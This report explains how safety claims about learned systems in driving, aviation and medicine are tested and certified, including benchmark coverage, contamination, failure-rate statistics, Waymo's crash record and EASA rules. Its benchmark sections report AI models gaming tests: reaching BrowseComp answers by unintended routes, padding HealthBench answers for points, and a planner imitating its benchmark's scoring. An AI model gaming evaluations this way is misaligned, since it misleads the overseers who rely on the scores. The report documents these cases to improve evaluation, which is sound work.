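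The score in the last row drops from 94 to 80 because the simulated traffic moved differently from the original traffic and the recorded human drive could not respond to it, not because the human drove badly. Learned planners can respond, but they still tend to score lower with reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, from 2025, scored 89.9 with replayed traffic and 82.8 with reactive traffic. The lower figure is probably closer to what would happen on a road, but nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow a simple rule and do not swerve, hesitate or make mistakes as people do.

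### How much of the operating domain a test covers

Aviation regulators want to know whether tests have covered the whole operational design domain. European guidance requires this but does not specify how to show it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing the domain into cells and counting those that contain at least one tested scenario:

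coverage = tested cells / all relevant cells

Coverage is sufficient only when it equals 1. The researchers at the German Aerospace Center applied this to VCAS, the vertical collision-avoidance system they had also used in the work on safety nets. VCAS has five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory.

| Step | Cells left |
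|---|---|
| Divide all five variables into ranges | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advisory and keep the other aircraft level | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that cannot lead to a conflict in time, or in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |

The last step uses simple physics. The aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near collision means less than 100 feet of vertical separation. With τ seconds left, a conflict is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most:

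100 + 53.3τ feet

With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet, so engineers need not test a difference of 1,200 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the limit reaches the edge of the domain at 1,500 feet, so it rules out no differences.

The team then checked 1.97 million rows of data from its own earlier simulations. The rows fell into only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells (2.62%). Low coverage is unsurprising because the scenarios had other purposes, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its coverage. The method also lists the empty cells, which engineers can turn into new scenarios.

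Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction keeps every combination relevant to safety is doubtful. Keeping the intruder level cut the number of cells by a factor of 32, but it left out every intruder that is climbing or descending. Ignoring the previous advisory cut the number by a further factor of nine, yet the ACAS Xu networks were strongly biased towards repeating their last advice, and one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found followed a sudden switch. Removing cells in which the aircraft are moving apart is also risky. If an aircraft is safely descending away from an intruder above it and the network tells it to climb, that mistake happens in a cell the method leaves out. Bak and Tran found this kind of failure in the horizontal system, where a turn caused a collision between aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely.

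The researchers acknowledge that even full coverage would not prove that the system behaves correctly. A cell counts as tested after one scenario, but a network can still fail elsewhere in that cell. Nearby inputs can also produce very different values inside a network. Coverage is best understood as a way to find untested conditions.

Filling gaps in a benchmark with public data is difficult. Near collisions are rare, and airlines usually share flight recordings under confidentiality rules that protect crews. Manufacturers have commercial reasons to keep their data private. Most of the images in LARD, a 2023 public dataset for runway detection, were made with Google Earth. Simulation can supply images for any missing case, but somebody still has to show that they resemble what a real camera records.

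### Test items in the training data

A model can score well on a benchmark because it saw the answers during training, and developers cannot always rule this out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained only on the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that the training data had also included the public test items. The benchmark remained useful despite the error because it also had a semi-private set that Anthropic had not used in training, and the company replaced the published scores with results from that set.

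Another remedy is to write new test items after training ends. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original benchmark and 39% on flaws from the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity with the old flaws may explain part of the drop, but the new flaws may also have been harder, and the scores alone are not enough to separate these effects. New items are most informative when organisers match their difficulty to the old ones.

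Models that can search the web may find a test's answers online while taking it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered one score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 74.72% to 74.01% after an improved check found nine more answers reached in unintended ways. Anthropic could make this correction only because it had kept records of how the model reached each answer.

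Hospitals can more easily test a model on records that could not have been in its training data, by using patients admitted after that data ends.

### Tuning to the score

Developers can also raise a score without seeing the test items. On HealthBench, longer answers have more chances to satisfy a criterion, so a model can gain points by writing more. OpenAI therefore subtracts points for length. On the Professional version, each 500 characters beyond 2,000 costs 1.47 points. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and earned 68.2 points before the adjustment:

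68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 ≈ 64.7

Correcting for answer length can reverse a ranking. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 led GPT-6 Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the correction, and GPT-6 Astra led 58.3 to 56.5 after it. The correction removes the incentive to pad answers, but the result now depends on the size of the penalty OpenAI chose, and no experiment with patients supports one value over another.

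The driving planner PDM-Closed chooses among 15 options using a close imitation of the nuPlan benchmark's own scoring rule, so part of its score of 92 reflects knowledge of the test. When researchers added crash sites and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenarios in 2024, PDM-Closed did much worse. Tuning on separate data can reveal the same problem, as it did for the certified training methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared.

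### Averages that hide severe errors

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about chest pain, and 10 of them are having a heart attack. A chatbot that tells everyone to rest is right 99% of the time but wrong for all 10 of those people. The ambulance example has the same problem on a smaller scale, since an answer that could lead to a death still scores 67%, more than GPT-6 Astra's average on HealthBench.

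An average can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. GPT-5 scored only 45.5% in the psychiatric test but recognised all 28 emergencies. Its errors were mostly in the less urgent cases, and on average it rated cases as more urgent than they were. Overrating urgency wastes clinicians' time but is much safer than underrating it. Reporting results separately for each level of urgency shows where the errors fall, although 28 cases are too few to show that missed emergencies are rare.

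Variation between repeated answers also matters, because a patient normally sees only one. TechRound reports that when OpenAI put the same HealthBench question to a model 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. A developer who publishes only the average hides that variation. The National Academies committee has proposed dividing benchmarks into scenarios and stating the possible harm in each. This would help with severe errors, as long as each dangerous scenario has enough cases.

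### Whether a test measures what its name says

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* ranks language models for healthcare work, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with a score of 58. Only two of its six parts, worth 35% of the score, are specific to health. The rest test general abilities such as office work, using software tools and reasoning over long documents. Clinicians need these abilities, and Artificial Analysis publishes the weights, but a model could rise in the ranking without any improvement in its medical knowledge.

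It can also be unclear which system earned a score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar game-like environments, as giving the model 63% or 99% depending on how it was connected to the test. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* explains that independent testers could not fully measure Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards blocked some questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A hospital or carmaker can address these problems by testing the exact combination of model, software and safeguards that it will use.

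It is harder to establish whether a higher score leads to better results in use. OpenAI reports that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on older versions did. This is useful evidence, but those tests also assess models, not the results of using them. The Oxford experiment compared test scores with people's decisions and found that the scores did not predict them. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could make the same comparison by asking volunteers to use both and checking whether the higher-scoring chatbot also leads to better decisions.

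## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies in the psychiatric test, but a chatbot that missed 5% of emergencies would also recognise all 28 about 24% of the time. The same arithmetic limits what we can learn about failure rates from flight hours or driven miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is:

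P(no failure) = e^(−λn)

The chance of no failure in n hours equals 5% when λn = ln 20, which is about 3. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would get through n hours without a failure less than 5% of the time, so engineers who see no failure in n hours can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The rule also works for counts. If GPT-5's 28 answers were independent, we can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 3/28, or 11%, of such emergencies. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row.

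The 95% means that an unacceptable system would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on what engineers knew beforehand. The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the system fails once during the test and 6.3/n if it fails twice.

To show that a flight system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours of testing. Testing one unit continuously would take about 340,000 years, and testing a thousand units at once would take about 340 years.

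Two papers drew this conclusion for software in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, gave a formula for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing:

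P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 perfect hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of a million more.

The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. But the fleet would fly only about 100 million hours before retiring, a thirtieth of the hours needed to prove the claim.

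Fixing bugs found during testing does not close the gap, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later fixes tend to improve reliability less. In one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement of six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

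Systems that act less often are easier to test. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs per second. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected time to the first failure would fall to 16 months. A network that reads medical scans is closer to this case, but 16 months of testing at that rate would require about 400 million scans, each with a known correct answer.

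### How many miles a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match this rate takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

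| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. The same fleet would need about 500 years to complete this test for deaths. A larger improvement takes fewer miles to show, but never fewer than 275 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish that automated cars are safe before they go on sale.

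### Starting with prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a car's safety before road testing it, such as a proof that its monitor works or results from simulation. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road tests, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. If the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on these prior probabilities, which nobody can justify in detail.

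*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. The method then uses whichever set of probabilities consistent with that belief gives the least favourable answer.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the goal it refers to, and p the higher failure rate that the road test is meant to rule out. With no deaths, the worst case is that the car either only just meets the goal, with probability θ, or is only just worse than p. Setting the final confidence to 95% gives:

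n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Here p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is a hundredth of that. For θ = 0.9, the numerator is ln 2.11 = 0.747, so n is about 69 million miles.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Miles without a death needed to show it is at least as safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

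The amount of road testing needed depends heavily on the engineer's prior belief. In the bottom row, an engineer who is already 95% confident needs none, so a regulator has to examine the reasons for that confidence at least as closely as the mileage.

One possible reason is a developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no earlier knowledge. Eight successes out of eight would give a 90% chance. But a success here means a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and by the rule of three, confirming each earlier success would take about 27 billion miles of driving. Proofs about simple safety components are a more practical source of confidence, although they depend on their assumptions.

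The saving also disappears once deaths occur. Zhao and colleagues considered a fleet that has had 43 deaths and must be shown to have a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers. The standard method requires 5 billion miles, while theirs requires 79 billion, even with the same 90% prior confidence. That many deaths would be almost impossible for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so they are strong evidence against the prior belief that had shortened the test.

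The method doesn't reduce testing enough for aviation. Being 90% confident beforehand that a system is 100 times better than the target of one failure per billion hours would cut the required testing from 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which would take one unit about 86,000 years.

These calculations also treat every mile as an independent test, although a car that makes a mistake at one junction may well repeat it at the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may be related and finds that several failures in a row increase the further testing needed.

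### Making rare events common in a simulator

A simulator can run far more miles than a fleet, but most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for the change. If engineers run N simulations, the estimated probability of a crash is:

p̂ = (1/N) × sum of Iᵢ × f(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Iᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. f(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's situation on real roads, and g(xᵢ) is its probability in the simulator.

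Suppose a child runs out in one of every 100,000 drives past a row of parked cars, and the automated car hits the child in 1% of those cases, so the true risk is one in 10 million drives. Estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96 crashes by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or about 960 million ordinary simulated drives.

Now let the child run out in half of the simulated drives. The car hits the child in 0.5% of all drives, so 96 crashes take only 19,200. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, and the estimate is:

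p̂ = 96 × 0.00002 / 19,200 = 1 in 10 million

This gives the right answer with 50,000 times fewer simulations. Real traffic is harder because engineers do not know in advance which of many possible situations will make a particular car fail. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that matter most. They then tested a real automated car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that this was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic.

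The weights correct only for the changes engineers made on purpose. If the simulated camera shows children more clearly than the real one, the real car might hit the child in 5% of cases instead of the simulated 1%. The true risk would then be five times the estimate, and running more simulations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If the simulator never produces a child on a scooter, such crashes add nothing to the estimate, however often they happen on the road.

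Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and made a similar point. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence depended more on whether engineers could trust the software that runs the tests and checks the results. If there is a 5% chance that this software is badly wrong, no number of simulated miles can by itself justify more than 95% confidence. That may be enough for a comparison with human drivers, but the aviation target allows much less doubt.

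### Using minor crashes to predict severe ones

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so developers can measure them much sooner. They could then estimate the rate of severe crashes as:

severe rate = minor rate × (severe crashes per minor crash)

The last term is the difficult one. Developers usually know its value for human drivers, but they can't measure it for an automated car without waiting for severe crashes, and they were trying to avoid that wait.

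Waymo's robotaxis show that the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes can change. According to Waymo's figures through June 2026, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the distance its cars drove, including 58 with a serious injury or death, or about one serious crash for every 18 injury crashes. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes. At the human ratio, about 10 of them would have been serious, but only 3 were.

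In this case the prediction was too pessimistic, but it could as easily be too optimistic if minor and severe events have different causes. An insulin pump may cause frequent mild lows because its doses are slightly too large, and a rare severe low because its glucose sensor is faulty. Slightly smaller doses would make the mild lows less common without fixing the sensor.

Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from an automated car, are an even less reliable substitute. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a fall in disengagements. A car that doesn't detect its own mistakes may hand over control less often than one that does, and moving a test fleet to easier roads can also lower the count.

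### What Waymo's fleet has shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals that assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

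| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction varied by type of crash. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes.

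The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported crashes in its figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

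This baseline is an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo also cites a study of 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that injury claims for Waymo's cars were 90% lower than for newer human-driven cars and 92% lower than for all human-driven cars.

An independent IIHS study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall conclusion. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded crashes too minor for a person to report to the police and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

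The results for individual cities agree less well. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. In Austin, where IIHS had little data, it found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The two comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, and IIHS had to judge from short descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage, so Waymo's results are weak evidence about automated cars in general.

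Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that human crash rates vary so much with conditions that companies can choose a flattering baseline. In Waymo's own benchmarks, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo does publish the data others need to try a different baseline. Koopman also argues that a good average can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' reservation that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

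### What the fleet's record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its total now almost exactly matches the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. After one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

The category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in the table were fatal, unless Waymo could not obtain the police report for another fatal crash. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over the same distance would have resulted in about three deaths. The record is therefore compatible with anything from no fatal crashes to roughly the human average. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes motorways, lorries and motorcycles.

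The large fall in serious injuries and Waymo's work on reconstructed fatal crashes make a lower death rate likely. Both are indirect evidence, and the first depends on the same assumption as any other inference from less severe crashes.

### Why an update puts earlier miles in question

Waymo accumulated the 271.3 million miles with many versions of its software. Koopman points out that every update, perhaps every week, could invalidate earlier experience. Most updates presumably improve the car, but one that fixes a common fault can introduce a rare and worse one. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a related failure.

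Waymo combines the miles driven by its different versions because each version alone would have too few. Its total was just over 220 million miles at the end of March, and the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week. At that pace, by the rule of three, a new version would need nearly four weeks without a serious crash to show that its rate is below the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Showing the same for deaths would take about 16 months without a death, and few versions are likely to stay in service that long.

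Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old record an engineer can keep. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence when combined with the earlier 90% belief. The miles that version B needs depend on how sure the engineer is that it is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
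| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about the update adds 19 million miles of testing. With a 20% doubt, version B needs more miles than version A did, because engineers started with a strong belief that A was 100 times safer than people, but believe only that B is probably no worse than A. If they can justify the original belief for B directly, for example by repeating the proofs and simulations on the new software, they can start again and need only 69 million miles.

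The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, a result reported as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance on average, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. The Atlanta record alone is therefore weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, and confidence in their safety depends mainly on how similar Atlanta's roads are to those of Waymo's other cities.

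*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that each software version needs some road testing of its own, because improvement across earlier versions does not guarantee that the next one will be better.

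## How evidence becomes approval in aviation, medicine and road transport

No practical amount of testing can show that a system fails only once in a billion hours, and a proof or a causal analysis covers only part of a system's behaviour. Before a regulator can approve a learned component, someone has to explain how the evidence fits together and why it is enough. In many industries this explanation is a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recommended them for infusion pumps since 2014.

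### What a safety case contains

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes relevant facts, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the thrust reverser, the claim might be that the software never opens it in flight. The evidence is that a tester tried every combination of sensor readings and the software sent the command only when the sensors showed weight on the wheels. The argument is that an aircraft in flight has no weight on its wheels. This assumes that the sensors work. If ice can jam a sensor in its "on the ground" position, the claim may be false even though the test results are correct.

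Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0, want developers to write down every defeater they can think of, then either answer each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A short case for a runway detector

Suppose a camera network finds the four corners of a runway, and the system uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and display guidance to the pilot. The engineers treat misleading guidance as a major failure and, to keep the example simple, allow it on one approach in 100,000. Their main claim is that the system meets this limit in daylight and clear weather at 50 listed runways. They support it with four smaller claims:

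| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise never moves a corner by more than two pixels | A proof covering small pixel changes to each of 5,000 images | A new image has no proof, and haze is not a small pixel change |
| The system hides the guidance if the corners do not fit the runway's known shape | A proof of the monitor's code | An error that moves all four corners together may still fit the shape |
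| The network finds the runway from the runway itself | A causal analysis, in which engineers change the surrounding fields and roads and check that the corners stay in place | The network may rely on something nobody thought to change |
| The network is rarely wrong | 3,000 test approaches without a misleading result | 3,000 approaches are too few |

By the rule of three, 3,000 approaches without an error support an upper limit of about one error in 1,000 approaches. The monitor would have to catch 99% of the network's errors to reduce that limit to one in 100,000. The three simple runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested together caught only 48% of errors.

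A better monitor would not remove the need for testing. To show that it catches 99% of errors, engineers would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. If the network makes one error per 1,000 approaches, collecting 300 errors would take about 300,000 approaches, as many as testing the whole system directly would take. Engineers can create artificial errors instead, but they have to show that these resemble real ones.

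The two-pixel limit also needs justification. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out that a verifier can be sound even when the formal specification leaves out part of what people need. Here, the pilot needs an accurate position, and whether a two-pixel error is small enough depends on the camera and the distance to the runway.

The whole case also depends on the claim that the images and test approaches represent those pilots will meet in service, but none of the evidence supports that claim. The proof covers only close neighbours of the 5,000 images, and the causal analysis starts from the same images. The engineers chose the days and airports for the test approaches. A coverage analysis would reveal missing combinations of the conditions on the engineers' list, but not a condition missing from the list, such as half-melted snow or a newly painted cross on a closed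 runway.

The engineers can reduce their dependence on this claim by requiring the pilot to check the guidance against the view outside. But then they need evidence that pilots will notice an error. Tan cites research showing that both experts and beginners become complacent about automation, and that training alone does not prevent the resulting mistakes. In one of the studies, explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct.

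### Do safety cases work?

The best-known failure of a safety case involves the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its recent safety case had rated the relevant fire hazard as improbable. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and left about 40% of the hazards open. People had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

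Nancy Leveson, who developed the systems-theoretic approach to accidents, argued in 2011 that this danger is inherent in the method. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Recording defeaters is partly a response to this criticism, but it helps only if people look hard for them. A developer with a delivery date has little reason to find a defeater that would require another year of testing, so an independent reviewer should probably look for them too.

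Another precaution is to fix the rules for accepting evidence before seeing it. Tan did this when using AI to help design part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses were within their limits, but the simulation did not meet the accuracy standard set in advance, so the stress results did not count as a pass and the decision went to an engineer.

Research on whether safety cases prevent accidents is limited. A NASA-funded team led by David Rinehart found in 2017 that support for safety cases came mostly from practitioners' experience, not controlled comparisons. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and found plausible examples in which each method gave a misleading answer. No good experiment has tested the charge that safety cases suffer from confirmation bias, though the Nimrod case fits it closely.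 A safety case makes the reasoning visible so that critics can challenge it, but nobody has shown that regulators who require one approve fewer dangerous systems.

Lee and colleagues note that many applications depend on a large learned model from another company, which may change it without notice. The case would then describe an earlier version of the system.

### EASA's learning assurance

Civil aviation relies mainly on detailed standards such as DO-178C, in which the safety argument is mostly implicit. EASA, the European regulator, is extending this approach to learned components through "learning assurance". This covers the planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust (paraphrased from the definition quoted in Bezzecchi, Fabre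 and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V. The left side runs down from system requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for learning, which makes a W. For the runway detector, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Write the system's requirements and define the conditions in which the network must work.
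2. Collect and label images that represent those conditions, and keep the training, validation and test sets separate.
3. Train the network and verify it on the independent test set.
4. Convert it into software for the flight computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. Test the network in the complete system against the original requirements.

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has. Its EASA (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific regulators gives four levels, to which the table adds runway examples:

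| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information without a link to decisions | Sorts recorded landing images after a flight |
| 1 | Assists a person | Shows the pilot where the runway is |
| 2 | Acts under human oversight | Flies the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Lands an aircraft that has no pilot aboard |

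The evidence required also depends on the severity of a failure, which is separate from these levels. EASA has said it will at first accept only learned components whose software is below Levels A and B, the two most critical software levels in aviation, and whose training is supervised and finished before use. The runway display could qualify because a major failure corresponds to Level C. A version that landed the aircraft by itself would not qualify because it could cause a catastrophe.

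### Generalisation, robustness and formal methods

One of EASA's objectives, LM-04, asks for quantifiable bounds on how well a network generalises. The simplest bound uses test images that played no part in training. To be confident that the error rate on them is within ε of the true rate, with a chance δ of being wrong, a developer needs this many images:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 5%, 10,000 images give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. A margin of one in 100,000 would require 18 billion images. The rule of three would require only about 300,000, but it applies only if the network makes no mistakes. Both calculations assume that the images are independent and come from the same distribution as those in service, which the runway case could not support. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to combine such theory with extensive testing on varied and difficult data.

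For robustness, EASA wants evidence that the network is stable throughout its operational design domain, including in unusual cases. Christensen and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this because no finite test set covers a very large input space. Their safety net avoids the problem by restricting a collision-avoidance network to inputs they have already checked, but it is not possible to list and check every image a camera could produce.

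Formal methods are an obvious candidate to fill this gap. EASA & Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that these methods can assess a neural network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for several of EASA's objectives. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is still exploring whether to accept them as a way to comply. A developer can therefore offer a formal proof about a network as evidence, but should not expect it to replace testing and must agree with EASA on how much it counts.

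### The European proposals of 2025 and 2026

EASA turned these ideas into a regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2, and includes supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which uses training data without labelled answers. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal limits how critical an AI system may be at first and bans learning during operation. Developers would have to show that their data represent the operating conditions. Organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators and monitor systems in service for deviations, because this monitoring is the only direct check on whether the data were representative.

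The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter approach. It told Halldale that AI should never have even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable there. Taken literally, this would exclude the runway detector, because nobody can trace how it gets from pixels to runway corners. EASA instead asks for an explanation suited to the person who needs it, along with other safeguards. This is more practical, but regulators must judge how much explanation is enough.

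The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will connect the general requirements to the rules for particular parts of aviation.

EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules). Comments closed on 12 August. Concept papers are guidance, not regulations, but EASA uses them to set conditions for individual projects. The agency still treats generalisation and robustness as properties an applicant must demonstrate. Its September paper suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions.

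### The joint standard and the FAA

European and American regulators normally accept the same technical standards, which saves manufacturers from certifying an aircraft twice. The shared standard for machine learning is meant to be ED-324, known in the United States as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

The committee had aimed for June. The first ballot alone drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation. The first edition will cover only supervised learning that finishes before use, and only up to Level C. Developers who use unsupervised learning may therefore find that EASA's proposal covers their work but the joint standard does not.

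The FAA has preferred to start with individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is rated Level D, the second least critical level, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. It did not relax the requirements for the network, even though the network is only a small part of a larger system.

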